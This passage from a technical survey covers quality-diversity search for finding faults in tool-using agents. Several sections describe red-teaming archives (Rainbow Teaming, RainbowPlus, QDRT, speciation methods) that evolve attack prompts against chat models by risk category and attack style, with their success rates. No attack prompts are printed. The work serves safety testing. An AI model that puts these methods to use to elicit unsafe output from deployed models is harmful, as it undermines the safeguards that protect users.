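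In a maze task, a grid archive filled 72% of its cells with two axes, 9% with ten and 0.5% with twenty. An archive of 5,000 Voronoi cells filled 73%, 46% and 40% with the same numbers of axes. Much of this difference comes from the number of cells, since 0.5% of the twenty-axis grid's roughly one million cells is about 5,000. A task with a six-legged robot gives better evidence. With six axes, both archives found gaits that moved the robot at 0.47 metres per second. With 24 axes, the grid's best gait reached only 0.16, while the Voronoi archive's reached 0.44. Vassiliades and colleagues explain that a huge grid has hardly any competition, because the algorithm picks parents from an enormous number of cells regardless of how well those parents perform.

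Voronoi cells require known limits for each axis and a way to measure distance. The distance between two delays is obviously the difference in seconds, but there is no natural distance between a timeout, a stale price and a changed field name. The method would therefore suit numerical features of faults better than named kinds.

#### Distance thresholds

An unstructured archive has no cells. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes a version in which a new item enters if it is further than a set distance from everything in the archive, or if it is better than its nearest neighbour. The archive's shape depends on the items the search finds, so nobody has to know the limits of the space or reserve cells for impossible combinations. Early versions let items crowd together far more closely than the threshold was meant to allow. To prevent this, *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017)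 measures a new item's distance to its nearest neighbour, instead of averaging over several neighbours as earlier novelty scores did. An item that is too close can still enter if it improves the quality or spread of the archive.

Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dominated Novelty Search* that the threshold is hard to tune, because the best value differs greatly between tasks and one value may not suit every part of the space.

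#### Several items in a cell

A cell can hold more than one item, which helps when scores are noisy because an item that scores high by chance no longer removes the others in its cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) applies this idea to prompts that attack chat models, with one axis for the category of harm and another for the style of attack. A judge model estimates the probability that the chat model's answer is unsafe, and every new prompt that scores above 0.6 joins its cell without replacing anything.

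Against one 8-billion-parameter model, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming, an earlier archive with one prompt per cell, collected 100. On one set of starting prompts, 87% of the RainbowPlus prompts succeeded, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. The RainbowPlus rate rose to 96% when Dang and colleagues counted only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. RainbowPlus also replaced Rainbow Teaming's pairwise comparisons of prompts with a numerical score, so the improvement may not come from storing more prompts in each cell.

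Variety did not increase a hundredfold along with the number of prompts. Both methods had a diversity score of about 0.84, but Dang and colleagues computed RainbowPlus's score from only one prompt per cell. The score also compares individual words, so rewording can raise it. Under the rule, prompts above the threshold don't compete within a cell, so near-copies can accumulate as long as they work. If the search chooses parents from all stored prompts with equal probability, crowded cells will produce more offspring, and the search will no longer divide its effort equally between types.

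#### Dominated Novelty Search

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do without both cells and a distance threshold. Their algorithm keeps a population of fixed size N and gives each item i a new score, its average distance to the k nearest items that have higher quality:

s_i = (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ K_i} dist(i, j)

where K_i contains those k items. The best item of all has no superior and receives an infinite score. The N items with the highest scores survive, so an item can stay either by being very good or by being unlike anything better.

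The booking agent's six faults show the effect. Let the distance between two faults be the number of features in which they differ (0, 1 or 2), and let k = 1.

| Fault | Quality | Nearest better fault | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: changed field name, permanent | 0.70 | None | Infinite |
| E: timeout, once | 0.45 | A, C or F | 2 |
| A: stale price, permanent | 0.60 | F | 1 |
| D: timeout, until the agent changes its action | 0.40 | E | 1 |
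| C: stale price, permanent | 0.55 | A | 0 |
| B: timeout, once | 0.10 | E | 0 |

With N = 4, the survivors are F, E, A and D, the same four faults as in the grid. With N = 2, only F and E survive. The timeout outlasts the stale price despite its lower quality, because it is less like F. The method lacks the grid's guarantee, because a new fault can push out a weaker one of a different type when the population is full.

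In tests on simulated walking robots, Dominated Novelty Search beat MAP-Elites on two tasks where parts of the descriptor space were unreachable, and matched it on a third where the grid fitted the space well. It also did better in mazes with descriptors of up to 60 numbers. A fault space with many impossible combinations resembles the first two tasks, but the method has no record of success in fault spaces. Its population also has no cells, so a developer can't use it to see which fault types are missing.

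#### Species formed by similarity

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped attack prompts into species as the search produced them, without a prepared list of types. Parents came mostly from within one species or from several different species, which was meant to stop one line of attack from taking over.

The experiments combined two measures of similarity with two ways of grouping prompts into species. One measure compared the prompts' embeddings, and the other used a model that judges whether one text implies another. Leader-follower grouping gathers prompts around the strongest member of each species. Incremental DBSCAN joins prompts through chains of close neighbours, so the two ends of a chain can be quite different. Each of the four combinations, and a baseline without species, had ten runs of 2,000 prompts.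 Each run's score was a moderation system's rating for illicit content in the defender's answers, averaged over the run's 50 best prompts.

| Method | Median score of the 50 best prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 2 |
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 0.69 | 89 |
| Implication, leader-follower | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| No species | 0.60 | – |

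All four combinations scored above the baseline, but the runs varied widely. The 95% intervals for DBSCAN's advantage over leader-follower grouping ran from −0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.315 with implication, so DBSCAN may have no advantage. The best prompts became more alike during the search under every method. Shelar and Desell did not test MAP-Elites, so their results don't show whether species preserve more variety than a grid.

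A typical run of DBSCAN with implication put 99.5% of its grouped prompts into one species. Many of its strongest prompts were variants of a few starting requests, yet its score tied for the highest. Chains of neighbours had joined unrelated topics. In an earlier check on 3,139 prompts, about 81% of the grouped prompts were in a species dominated by another topic, compared with 1.7% when DBSCAN used embeddings. A grid cannot merge types in this way because each fault's cell depends only on its own features.

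## What makes a fault worth keeping

Suppose every tool call in a run fails. The booking agent will always fail to book the flight, but so would any other agent. The agent also learns nothing from training on this fault, because everything it tries ends in the same failure. An archive that uses the failure rate as its quality score would still give the fault the highest possible score, and under the replacement rule no later fault could take its cell.

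The outage can be a useful test if the verifier rewards an honest report, because the agent can then pass. *Bench2Robust*, for example, includes runs in which the agent should give up and tell the user. The examples below assume that only a correct booking counts as success.

### Four scores

Let p(x) be the probability that the target agent completes the task under fault x, and p*(x) the same probability for the best possible agent. Four ways to judge a fault are then:

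failure rate = 1 − p(x)

regret = p*(x) − p(x)

learnability = p(x) × (1 − p(x))

minimal criterion: accept x only if a ≤ p(x) ≤ b

Regret is the gap between the best achievable success rate, p*(x), and the agent's own. Nobody has the best possible agent, so researchers substitute a reference agent. Its success rate can't exceed p*(x), so the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. A minimal criterion only accepts or rejects, so an archive needs another score to rank the faults that pass. POET, which generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, uses such a criterion to reject courses that are too easy or too hard for its current agents.

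The table applies all four to the outage and four other faults. The success rates are invented. The minimal criterion accepts faults under which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time.

| Fault | Agent's success | Best possible success | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability | Minimal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool always fails | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Rejected |
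| The first *search* call times out | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Rejected |
| *Price* gives yesterday's fare until the agent asks again | 40% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.24 | Accepted |
| *Book* reserves the wrong date, which its return shows | 0% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | Rejected |
| *Book* is down for the whole run in half of all runs | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | Accepted |

Only the failure rate gives the outage a high score, but the other scores also have flaws. The wrong date exposes a serious and avoidable weakness, since a careful agent would read the return and correct the booking. It has the highest regret in the table, yet learnability and the minimal criterion do not distinguish it from the outage, because this agent never succeeds under either fault. Learnability is highest for the random outage of *book*, which also meets the minimal criterion, although the agent can do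 nothing about it.

The best choice therefore depends on what the archive is for. A developer who wants to know where the agent is weak should prefer regret, because it picks out failures that a better agent would avoid. For reinforcement learning, learnability has a practical advantage. It equals the variance of a result that is either 1 or 0, and GRPO learns only from differences between results in the same group. If the agent makes eight attempts, the group size that Wu and colleagues used, the chance of at least one success and one failure is

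1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 34% when p is 0.05. When p is zero, every attempt gets the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A developer could still train the agent on the wrong date by showing it a successful run from the reference agent.

The gap Δ in NoisyAgent's schedule compares an agent's performance with and without noise. It resembles regret, but measuring regret requires a reference agent that faces the same fault. The total outage would produce a large Δ because the agent does well when its tools work.

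### Failure and regret in generated scenarios

The archives that best illustrate these scores come from robotics and games, not from tool faults. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, scored scenarios by how badly they went. In their simulation, a user steers a robot arm towards a bottle with a joystick, while the robot guesses which bottle the user wants and helps the user reach it. A scenario specifies where the bottles stand and how far the user strays from a straight path at five points. Its quality is the time the robot takes to reach the right bottle, up to ten seconds.

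The equivalent of a total outage here is a user who steadily pushes the joystick the wrong way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that such extreme cases are easy to find and unlikely to happen. They limited each deviation to five centimetres and looked for failures across a grid instead of searching for the single worst scenario. One grid divided the distance between two bottles into 25 intervals and the size of the user's deviations into 100. They compared MAP-Elites with purely random search and CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that searches for the single worst scenario. Each method tested 10,000 scenarios, and MAP-Elites drew its first 100 at random.

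| Search | Cells filled | QD-score | Average time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |

The first two columns of results are averages over five trials. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' qualities over filled cells, so a search can raise it by filling more cells or by finding slower scenarios within them. The last column is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells. The optimiser found slower scenarios per cell, but MAP-Elites had the higher QD-score because it filled many more cells. The same pattern holds for the other two grids, one with three bottles and one with an axis for how rationally the user behaves.

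A long completion time doesn't show that the robot was at fault, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different parts of the grid. Some failures were unsurprising because the user steered erratically and led the robot to the wrong bottle. But the robot also failed with a nearly perfect user when one bottle stood close behind the other. It stopped at the first bottle and stayed there while the user kept steering towards the second.

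They traced both kinds of failure to the robot's cost function, which assigned a much lower cost to reaching a nearby bottle than a distant one. When they removed the term responsible, the robot reached the right bottle in both examples. They also found that a user who pushed as hard as possible could free the robot, so the task was still solvable. In effect, they did by hand, after the search, a check that a regret score would have built into it.

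#### Regret against reference players

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used regret to find weaknesses in TiZero, which had trained for 45 days on simulated eleven-a-side football. Their method, MADRID, searches over starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and has a separate layer for each of 51 reference players, for 8,160 cells in total. Of these reference players, 48 are versions of TiZero saved during its training and three are simple bots that come with the game.

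For a starting position θ, the quality is

V_θ(reference, TiZero) − V_θ(TiZero, TiZero)

where V is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if the other team does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps. Play stops after a goal. The score therefore asks how much better the reference does than TiZero when each takes the same side against TiZero. It can be as high as 2, if the reference scores where TiZero would concede. Football simulations involve chance, so Samvelyan and colleagues averaged the score over four repetitions.

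On random starting positions, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is stronger than all its references. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference outperformed TiZero, and references scored against it in about 70% of cases. A version of the search that kept an archive but drew every new position from scratch did almost as well at first and then fell behind, which suggests that stored positions were useful starting points.

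The elites revealed specific mistakes in TiZero's play. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders tried to block slow-moving opponents instead of tackling them, and one such opponent walked past three of them to score. It also shot from narrow angles and didn't pass to better-placed teammates. In each case a reference showed that a better result was possible from the same position, which makes these findings easier to interpret than a raw failure rate.

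But the score is only as good as the references. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger regret than earlier ones, and the simple bots did about as well as versions from the middle of training. A position that defeats every reference would score zero or less, even if a perfect player could win from it. References taken from the target's own training may also share its blind spots. For a tool-using agent, a developer could use several different models as references, plus a scripted solution where one exists. Each reference would need its own rollouts under every fault, so the choice also affects how much compute is needed.

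### Learnability in a changing archive

Learnability doesn't require a reference, because it uses only the agent's own success rate. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an archive of mathematical word problems that changes while a 7-billion-parameter language model trains on it. The same model writes the new problems. The archive has one axis, the problem's setting, with eight categories such as economic, scientific and recreational. Each category holds up to four problems, so the archive holds at most 32.

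The model attempts a problem K times and gets a share p̂ of the attempts right. Röpke and colleagues estimate its learnability as

K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

The first factor corrects for p̂(1 − p̂) being too low on average in a small sample. A new problem enters if it scores higher than one already in its category. Training draws on problems with high scores and on recent ones.

The simplest version of DéjàQ, called S, only moves problems to new settings. The full version, A, also inserts irrelevant sentences or changes the mathematics. Röpke and colleagues compared both with two baselines trained only on the original problems. One sampled these problems at random, and the other selected them using the same archive and learnability score as DéjàQ. All runs had 500 training steps. The table gives percentage accuracy. P1 and P2 are harder versions of the Symbolic test, which resembles the training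 data, while MATH-500 contains different kinds of problems.

| | Symbolic | P1 | P2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Original problems, random | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| Original problems, by learnability | 87.6 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
| DéjàQ-S | 94.1 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| DéjàQ-A | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

Selecting by learnability did not help on its own. When the archive contained only the original problems, the model did worse on P1 and P2 after training than before. The gains appeared when the archive also contained newly written problems. On MATH-500, even the full method's gain of 1.6 points is well within the uncertainty of about four points on each figure. The experiment did not combine new problems with a different quality score, so how much learnability contributed to the gains is unknown.

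The problems were often invalid. Röpke and colleagues checked them with a stronger model and judged 22.2% of the untrained model's problems invalid in version S and 43.7% in version A. After training, the figures were 35.7% and 36.6%. For the untrained model, problems with high learnability were less likely to be invalid, since a model rarely reaches the stated answer to an invalid problem. For the trained models, they were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger solver leaves fewer valid problems that are still hard, so invalid ones make up more of the hard problems that remain.

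The same could happen with faults. As an agent improves, most valid faults stop causing mixed results. But a verifier that wrongly rejects some correct bookings would keep causing mixed results, so the archive would store the verifier's mistakes as highly learnable faults.

### Checking that a fault is valid

A fault should be scored only if the task is still solvable, the agent encounters the fault, and the fault causes the failure. Each condition needs its own check, because the failure rate can be high even when one of them isn't met.

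The most direct way to check that a task is solvable under a fault is to complete it with the fault in place. A reference agent, a person, or a script that follows a known solution can do this. One success rules out a total outage, but a failure is weaker evidence because the attempt may have missed a solution that exists.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) set a related condition in *SSCBench* for faults that give the agent false information. They tested four kinds of fault in a simulated shop and airline. Three changed a value in a tool's return: a travel date, a payment type or the option chosen for a product. The fourth prevented a change to a reservation while the tool still reported success. They accepted a fault only if they could show a permitted sequence of calls that would reveal the truth under the fault before the agent first relied on the false information. The sequence could use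 only what the agent could know. They screened candidates until they had 30 cases of each kind.

This condition ensures the agent has a fair chance to notice the fault, but it is weaker than solvability because the sequence doesn't have to complete the task. An agent could learn that its reservation had not changed and still have no way to change it. An archive meant for training would need both checks.

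#### Whether the agent meets the fault

In SSCBench, the agent received the faulty return in 1,189 of the 1,191 runs with a fault. This is far better than in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where some kinds of fault fired in fewer than three quarters of trials. If runs in which the fault didn't fire were counted as successes, a fault that rarely fires would look harmless. A program can log whether a fault fired, so an archive can easily leave those runs out.

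*ToolHazard* shows how many candidates such checks can remove, though it concerns planted instructions rather than operational faults. Its developers built 60 training environments with five tasks each and applied six types of attack to every task, which gave 1,800 candidates. They then removed candidates with invalid constructions and those whose planted instruction the agent never encountered during the normal task. This removed 42% of the candidates and left 1,040.

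A filter based on normal runs can also discard useful faults. Suppose the booking agent has a refund tool that it calls only after paying twice. A fault in that tool would never fire in a normal run, but it could do serious damage if a timeout on *pay* led the agent to pay again. To keep this combination, the developer would have to check the refund fault in runs that already include the timeout.

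#### Whether the fault causes the failure

An agent can fail under a fault for unrelated reasons. For this reason, He and colleagues tested a model on a fault only if it had first completed the same task without one. That removes tasks the model can't do, but one success doesn't show that the model can do a task reliably. In Gupta's travel tests without faults, an agent that had succeeded once failed the same task about 14% of the time on a second run. A developer can estimate a fault's effect by running the same task several times with and without it and comparing the failure rates.

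A more specific check traces the false information through the run to see whether the agent used it. For example, if *price* returned 310 instead of 330, the agent might quote 310 to the traveller or use it to choose a flight. He and colleagues say that an agent adopts a fault when it treats the false information as true in a message or a tool call. Their automatic procedure, which had a written specification for each fault, agreed with human reviewers in 111 of 120 runs. General-purpose judges did worse. One of them, a language model that received the specification, gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent had not adopted the fault, and wrongly reported adoption in 16. It detected the bad data but attributed the error to the agent.

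Even when a fault does cause the failure, the same failure can have different explanations. Of 141 main runs with the suppressed reservation change, agents adopted the false report of success in 101. In 57 of these, the agent never saw the evidence against the report. In another 27, it saw the evidence only after relying on the report. In the other 17, it had the evidence first and relied on the report anyway. Training the agent to look up the reservation after each change might fix most of the failures, but not the 17 in which the agent already had the evidence.

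The outcome also depended heavily on how the tools prompted the agent to check. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, adoption rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. A fault's quality therefore depends on the task and tool design as well as the fault itself. If an archive stores only a description of the fault, a developer who reuses the fault elsewhere may not get the same score.

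#### The cost of unselected faults

Random injection skips most of these checks and can harm training. In the March 2026 experiments by Wu and colleagues, it did harm once errors reached 10% of tool calls, but a 5% rate was nearly harmless. If runs during reinforcement learning were about as long as those in the first stage of training and errors occurred independently, about 62% of runs would contain at least one error at the 10% rate, compared with 38% at 5%. That would fit the NoisyAgent result, in which noise in every rollout was worse than no noise.

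Wu and colleagues did not test whether selected faults avoid this harm. Their result is still a reason to select faults carefully, because each faulty rollout replaces a clean one. A fault that makes the task impossible, or that the agent cannot influence, uses up one of the limited number of faulty rollouts for no benefit.

### Lucky elites

A valid fault can still hold its cell through luck. Suppose 20 candidates of the same type each make the agent fail half the time, and each gets four rollouts. A candidate causes four failures out of four with probability 1/16, so the chance that at least one looks perfect is

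1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 72.5%

The archive records this candidate with a quality of 1.00. A later fault must score higher to replace it, which is impossible because no failure rate exceeds 1.00. Even a fault that really does defeat the agent nine times in ten could at best tie with it.

A harmless fault can also be promoted by chance. If the agent fails one run in eight without any fault, as in Gupta's tests, it will fail at least two of four rollouts about 8% of the time when a fault has no effect. Among 20 harmless faults, there is about an 81% chance that at least one will appear to cause that many failures.

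The other scores have the same problem. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time under an easy fault has about a 5% chance of succeeding in exactly two of four rollouts. Among 20 such faults, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces this result and receives the highest possible learnability estimate. DéjàQ's correction factor makes the estimate right on average for a single item, but it doesn't correct the bias from selecting the item with the highest estimate. Regret estimates are even noisier when they are the difference between two estimated success rates. MADRID's averages over four repetitions are therefore likely to overstate the regret of its elites.

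#### Spending more rollouts

Fontaine and Nikolaidis's own simulations contained no randomness, but they list several ways earlier work has dealt with it. The most common is to repeat each test and average the results. A search can run fewer tests by using information from similar items it has already tested, or by starting with few repetitions and adding more as the archive improves. A variant called Deep-Grid MAP-Elites keeps a small population in each cell instead of one elite.

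To see the drawbacks of these options, suppose 19 of the 20 candidates each make the agent fail half the time, and one makes it fail 80% of the time. The candidates arrive in random order, and ties go to whichever came first.

| Procedure for one cell | Rollouts | Chance that the best fault wins the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Four rollouts for each candidate | 80 | 26% |
| The same, then 20 new rollouts for the winner | 100 | 26% |
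| Four rollouts for each candidate, then 20 new ones for the top four | 160 | 59% |
| 20 rollouts for each candidate | 400 | 81% |

Retesting the winner corrects its score but not the choice of winner, because by then the archive has discarded the best fault in about three cases out of four. Keeping four candidates for a second round more than doubles the chance of finding the best one but takes twice the original compute. Giving every candidate 20 rollouts works better but takes five times as much compute as the simplest procedure.

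The second round should use only the new rollouts. If a fault with a true failure rate of 50% produced four failures in four rollouts and then ten in 20, pooling the results would give 58%. The fault was selected because of the first four rollouts, so they are not a fair sample.

Storing several faults in a cell helps only if later checks can separate the good ones from those that scored well by chance. DéjàQ keeps four problems in each category, reduces their stored scores over time, and updates a problem's score whenever training uses it. These updates take little extra compute because training needs the attempts anyway, and they lower the scores of problems that the model has since mastered. An archive for testing a fixed agent has no training attempts to reuse, so each check requires extra rollouts.

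#### Corrected archives

In uncertain quality-diversity, where scores or descriptors are noisy, researchers use a corrected archive to measure how much of an archive is due to luck. After the search, they test every elite many more times and average its quality and descriptor. The elites then compete again for places in an empty archive, using these averages.

Correction can empty cells as well as lower scores. Suppose one axis records whether the agent retries after the fault. A fault may enter the "no retry" cell because the agent happened not to retry in the first few rollouts. If the agent usually retries, the fault moves to another cell, where it may lose to the elite already there. The original cell stays empty unless another elite moves to it.

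Correction takes more rollouts as more cells are filled. At 100 new rollouts per elite, the nine-cell grid for the booking agent would take up to 900 rollouts, and a full grid of 8,160 cells, the size of MADRID's, would take 816,000. A regret score would also require rollouts by the reference agents. A developer with a large archive could correct a random sample of cells to estimate how inflated the scores are, then use the remaining rollouts on the elites that will go into the fault set. Neither step recovers the better faults that the search rejected.

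## Descriptors, and how red-teaming archives assign them

A descriptor is the set of features that determines a fault's type, and therefore its cell in the archive. Among faults that fall in the same cell, the archive keeps the one with the highest quality. If the features are badly chosen, the search discards faults worth keeping and stores several copies of one weakness.

### Tests of a good axis

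An axis should separate faults that call for different remedies. Sorting faults by airline does not do this, because an agent that checks the date of a fare avoids stale prices on every airline. An axis can also be too coarse. If one category covers every error message, a rate limit and an expired password compete for the same cell, and the archive keeps only one, even though the agent should wait after a rate limit and tell the user about an expired password.

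Labeling the same fault twice should give the same result. Suppose a language model rates how believable a false return looks, from 1 to 10, and gives the same fault a 6 on one reading and a 7 on the next. Chance then determines which stored fault it is compared with. Errors also accumulate across axes. If each of three labels is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 73% of faults land in the right cell.

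An axis should not measure the same thing as the quality score. Suppose quality is the share of rollouts in which the booking agent fails, and a developer adds an axis for how often it books the right flight. The row for "nearly always" can then hold only weak faults and the row for "almost never" only strong ones, so the axis ranks the faults without adding variety. Some correlation with quality is harmless. On an axis for how long a fault lasts, permanent faults usually do more damage than brief ones, but a single timeout on *pay* can still make the agent pay twice, so the row for brief faults can hold both weak and strong ones.

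The search must also be able to reach the cells. An axis for the number of tool calls that a fault affects might run from 0 to 50 in ten intervals. The successful runs that Wu and colleagues collected averaged 9.2 calls, so most of those intervals would stay empty however long the search ran. A search that favours empty cells would waste much of its effort trying to fill them.

Even useful distinctions can create more cells than a developer has rollouts to fill. With 4,000 rollouts and 20 per fault, a developer can test 200 faults, or about 22 per cell in a nine-cell grid. Splitting each cell into 100 intervals of delay makes 900 cells, of which at least 700 will stay empty. Many of the others will receive a single fault, which becomes the elite without being compared with any other.

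### Inputs and behaviour

An input-side axis describes what the adversary did, such as which tool it interfered with, while a behaviour-side axis describes how the agent responded, such as whether it repeated the call.

Two faults from the earlier grid, the timeout on *pay* and the relabelled payment confirmation, get separate cells if an axis records the kind of fault. If the axis records the agent's mistake instead, both fall under "paid twice" and compete for one cell. They belong together if looking up past payments before paying again would prevent both failures, but not if the agent also needs to learn to read unfamiliar labels.

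Behaviour-side axes can separate failures that look the same from the input side. In SSCBench, for example, only the rollouts could show whether an agent that believed a false report of success had seen the evidence against it.

The drawback of behaviour-side labels is that behaviour varies between rollouts, so chance can put a fault in the wrong cell. If an agent repeats the call in 60% of rollouts, the majority of five rollouts will give the wrong label about 32% of the time. These labels can also go out of date when the agent trains, because it may react differently to the same fault. Labels that describe the fault itself, such as a timeout on *pay*, stay correct after training.

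### Prescribed and measured labels

A prescribed descriptor is a cell label that the search chooses before it generates an item and does not check afterwards. A measured descriptor is a label that the search assigns after examining the finished item or the rollout it produced. Either kind can be used for an axis that describes the input. For example, a search can ask a language model for a role-play prompt and trust the result, or it can have a classifier decide whether the prompt is a role play. Behaviour is harder to prescribe because the adversary controls the fault but not the agent's reaction.

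Skipping the check is riskier when a language model writes the item than when a program does.

The archives that illustrate these choices come from red-teaming, so their results concern attacks and not operational faults in tools.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought MAP-Elites to prompts that attack language models, taking direct inspiration from the football archive MADRID. Their grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, which makes 100 cells. Each iteration has five steps:

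1. The search picks a stored prompt at random as the parent. It separately picks a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the parent to fit the target cell's risk category, then rewrites the result to fit its attack style.
3. A program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The chat model under attack answers the new prompt.
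5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt that already holds the target cell. The prompt behind the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

The judge votes several times, with the answers in both orders, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one at a time, and because no later prompt can beat a perfect score.

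After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew an unsafe answer from Llama 2-chat 7B, and the result for Llama 3-Instruct 8B was similar. For two less guarded models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These percentages exclude prompts that the search tried but did not keep in the archive. GPT-4 judged the answers. In a check on 100 cases, it agreed with people 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between people. Training Llama 2 on the archives also made it much harder to attack.

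#### Two tests of stepping stones

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions on Llama 2-chat 7B. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch. The other used stored prompts as parents but always aimed the new prompt at its parent's cell, which split the search into 100 separate searches. The full method had a higher success rate than either.

One experiment searched for trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right, using a grid with axes for topic, question word and length. Using stored questions as parents filled 97% of the cells at an average quality of 0.91, compared with 90% at 0.79 when writing each question from scratch.

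The version that stays within cells runs a separate search for each cell. For attack prompts, one joint search did better. Samvelyan and colleagues expected this because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. Different kinds of tool faults may have less in common.

#### Why the cells are prescribed

Rainbow Teaming files each prompt under the label that the mutator received. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell in advance: it avoids using a classifier, which could make mistakes; it directs the mutator to categories it would otherwise neglect; and it lets the search concentrate on cells without an effective prompt.

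Only the concern about classifiers is a reason not to check the label afterwards. The other two are reasons to aim a search at a neglected cell, and a search can do that and still measure which cell the result belongs in.

### Prompts in the wrong cell

The objection to prescribed labels is that the search may file a prompt in the wrong cell. Competition for cells makes this worse when misfiled prompts succeed more often than correctly filed ones. Suppose the target cell calls for slang, and the mutator starts from a strong role-play prompt. Four times out of five it writes a genuine slang prompt, which works 10% of the time. The fifth time it keeps the role play and adds a few slang words, which works 60% of the time. Out of 20 candidates, the 16 genuine slang prompts produce 1.6 successes on average and the four misfiled ones produce 2.4, or 60% of the total. The archive would then make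 slang look effective when role play was mainly responsible for the successes.

The judge in Rainbow Teaming would not catch this, because its instructions are to compare the answers and ignore the prompts. The similarity filter gives some protection against copying. Removing it raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but also raised a measure of shared wording within the archive from 0.42 to 0.79. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that the categories overlap, so without the filter the search reuses highly effective prompts in several cells. The filter discarded about 24% of mutated prompts, but it compares each prompt only with its parent and doesn't check whether the prompt fits its label.

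The evaluation did check the risk labels. The safety classifier Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the risk category assigned to the prompt. By this measure, 95% of the prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded, so most of the risk labels were at least defensible, although one answer can violate several categories. Neither measure of success tested whether a prompt had the attack style on its label.

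### Classifying the finished attack

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) assign both labels after the attack. Their method, QDRT, trains four small attacker models, each responsible for a share of the attack styles. Llama Guard assigns the risk category from the prompt and the answer, so this label depends on how the defending model responded. A general-purpose language model assigns the style from the prompt alone. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, for 154 cells. One style is a plain, undisguised request, so the grid has cells for prompts that a mutator failed to disguise.

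QDRT still aims at particular cells. At each step, an attacker receives a risk category c and a style s and writes a prompt x. If y is the defending model's answer, the reward is the average over possible answers of

P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × toxicity(x, y)

where each P is the probability that a classifier gives to the requested label, and toxicity is the probability that the answer is unsafe. An answer with a toxicity of 0.9 and a risk match of 0.9 earns 0.73 if the style match is also 0.9, but only 0.16 if the style match is 0.2. The attacker therefore gains little by ignoring the requested style. Whatever the request was, the search stores the prompt under the labels that the classifiers consider most likely.

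The main comparison is with GFlowNets, a method that trains a single attacker to produce many high-reward prompts instead of converging on the best one. The QD-score here is the total toxicity over all filled cells, so it can't exceed 154.

| Model under attack | Coverage, GFlowNets | Coverage, QDRT | QD-score, GFlowNets | QD-score, QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 97% | 89.0 | 101.3 |
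| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 99% | 73.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 97% | 97.3 | 129.6 |

On average, QDRT raised coverage by 19 percentage points and the QD-score by about a quarter. Most of the improvement came from filling more cells. The average toxicity per filled cell was slightly lower for QDRT than for GFlowNets on Llama (0.68 vs. 0.71) and Gemma (0.62 vs. 0.64), but clearly higher on Qwen (0.87 vs. 0.80).

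Measured labels also let researchers classify prompts that the search did not write. Wang and colleagues sorted existing benchmark prompts into the same grid, and the prompts filled only 11% to 13% of the cells. They also trained an attacker with a reward for toxicity but none for variety. Against Gemma, it covered 60% of the cells, down from 69% for the model it started from. This drop fits the pattern of collapse, measured here by named categories instead of distances between texts.

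The style classifier is the weak point. Wang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model in their first experiments and GPT-4.1 for the results in the table, but they give no accuracy figure for the style labels. Some labels look doubtful. For example, one prompt labelled as role play is a plain request for a misleading political speech and does not ask the model to adopt a persona. Like a mutator's errors, classifier errors can also put prompts in the wrong cells, where a strong mislabelled prompt will displace a weaker one that was labelled correctly.

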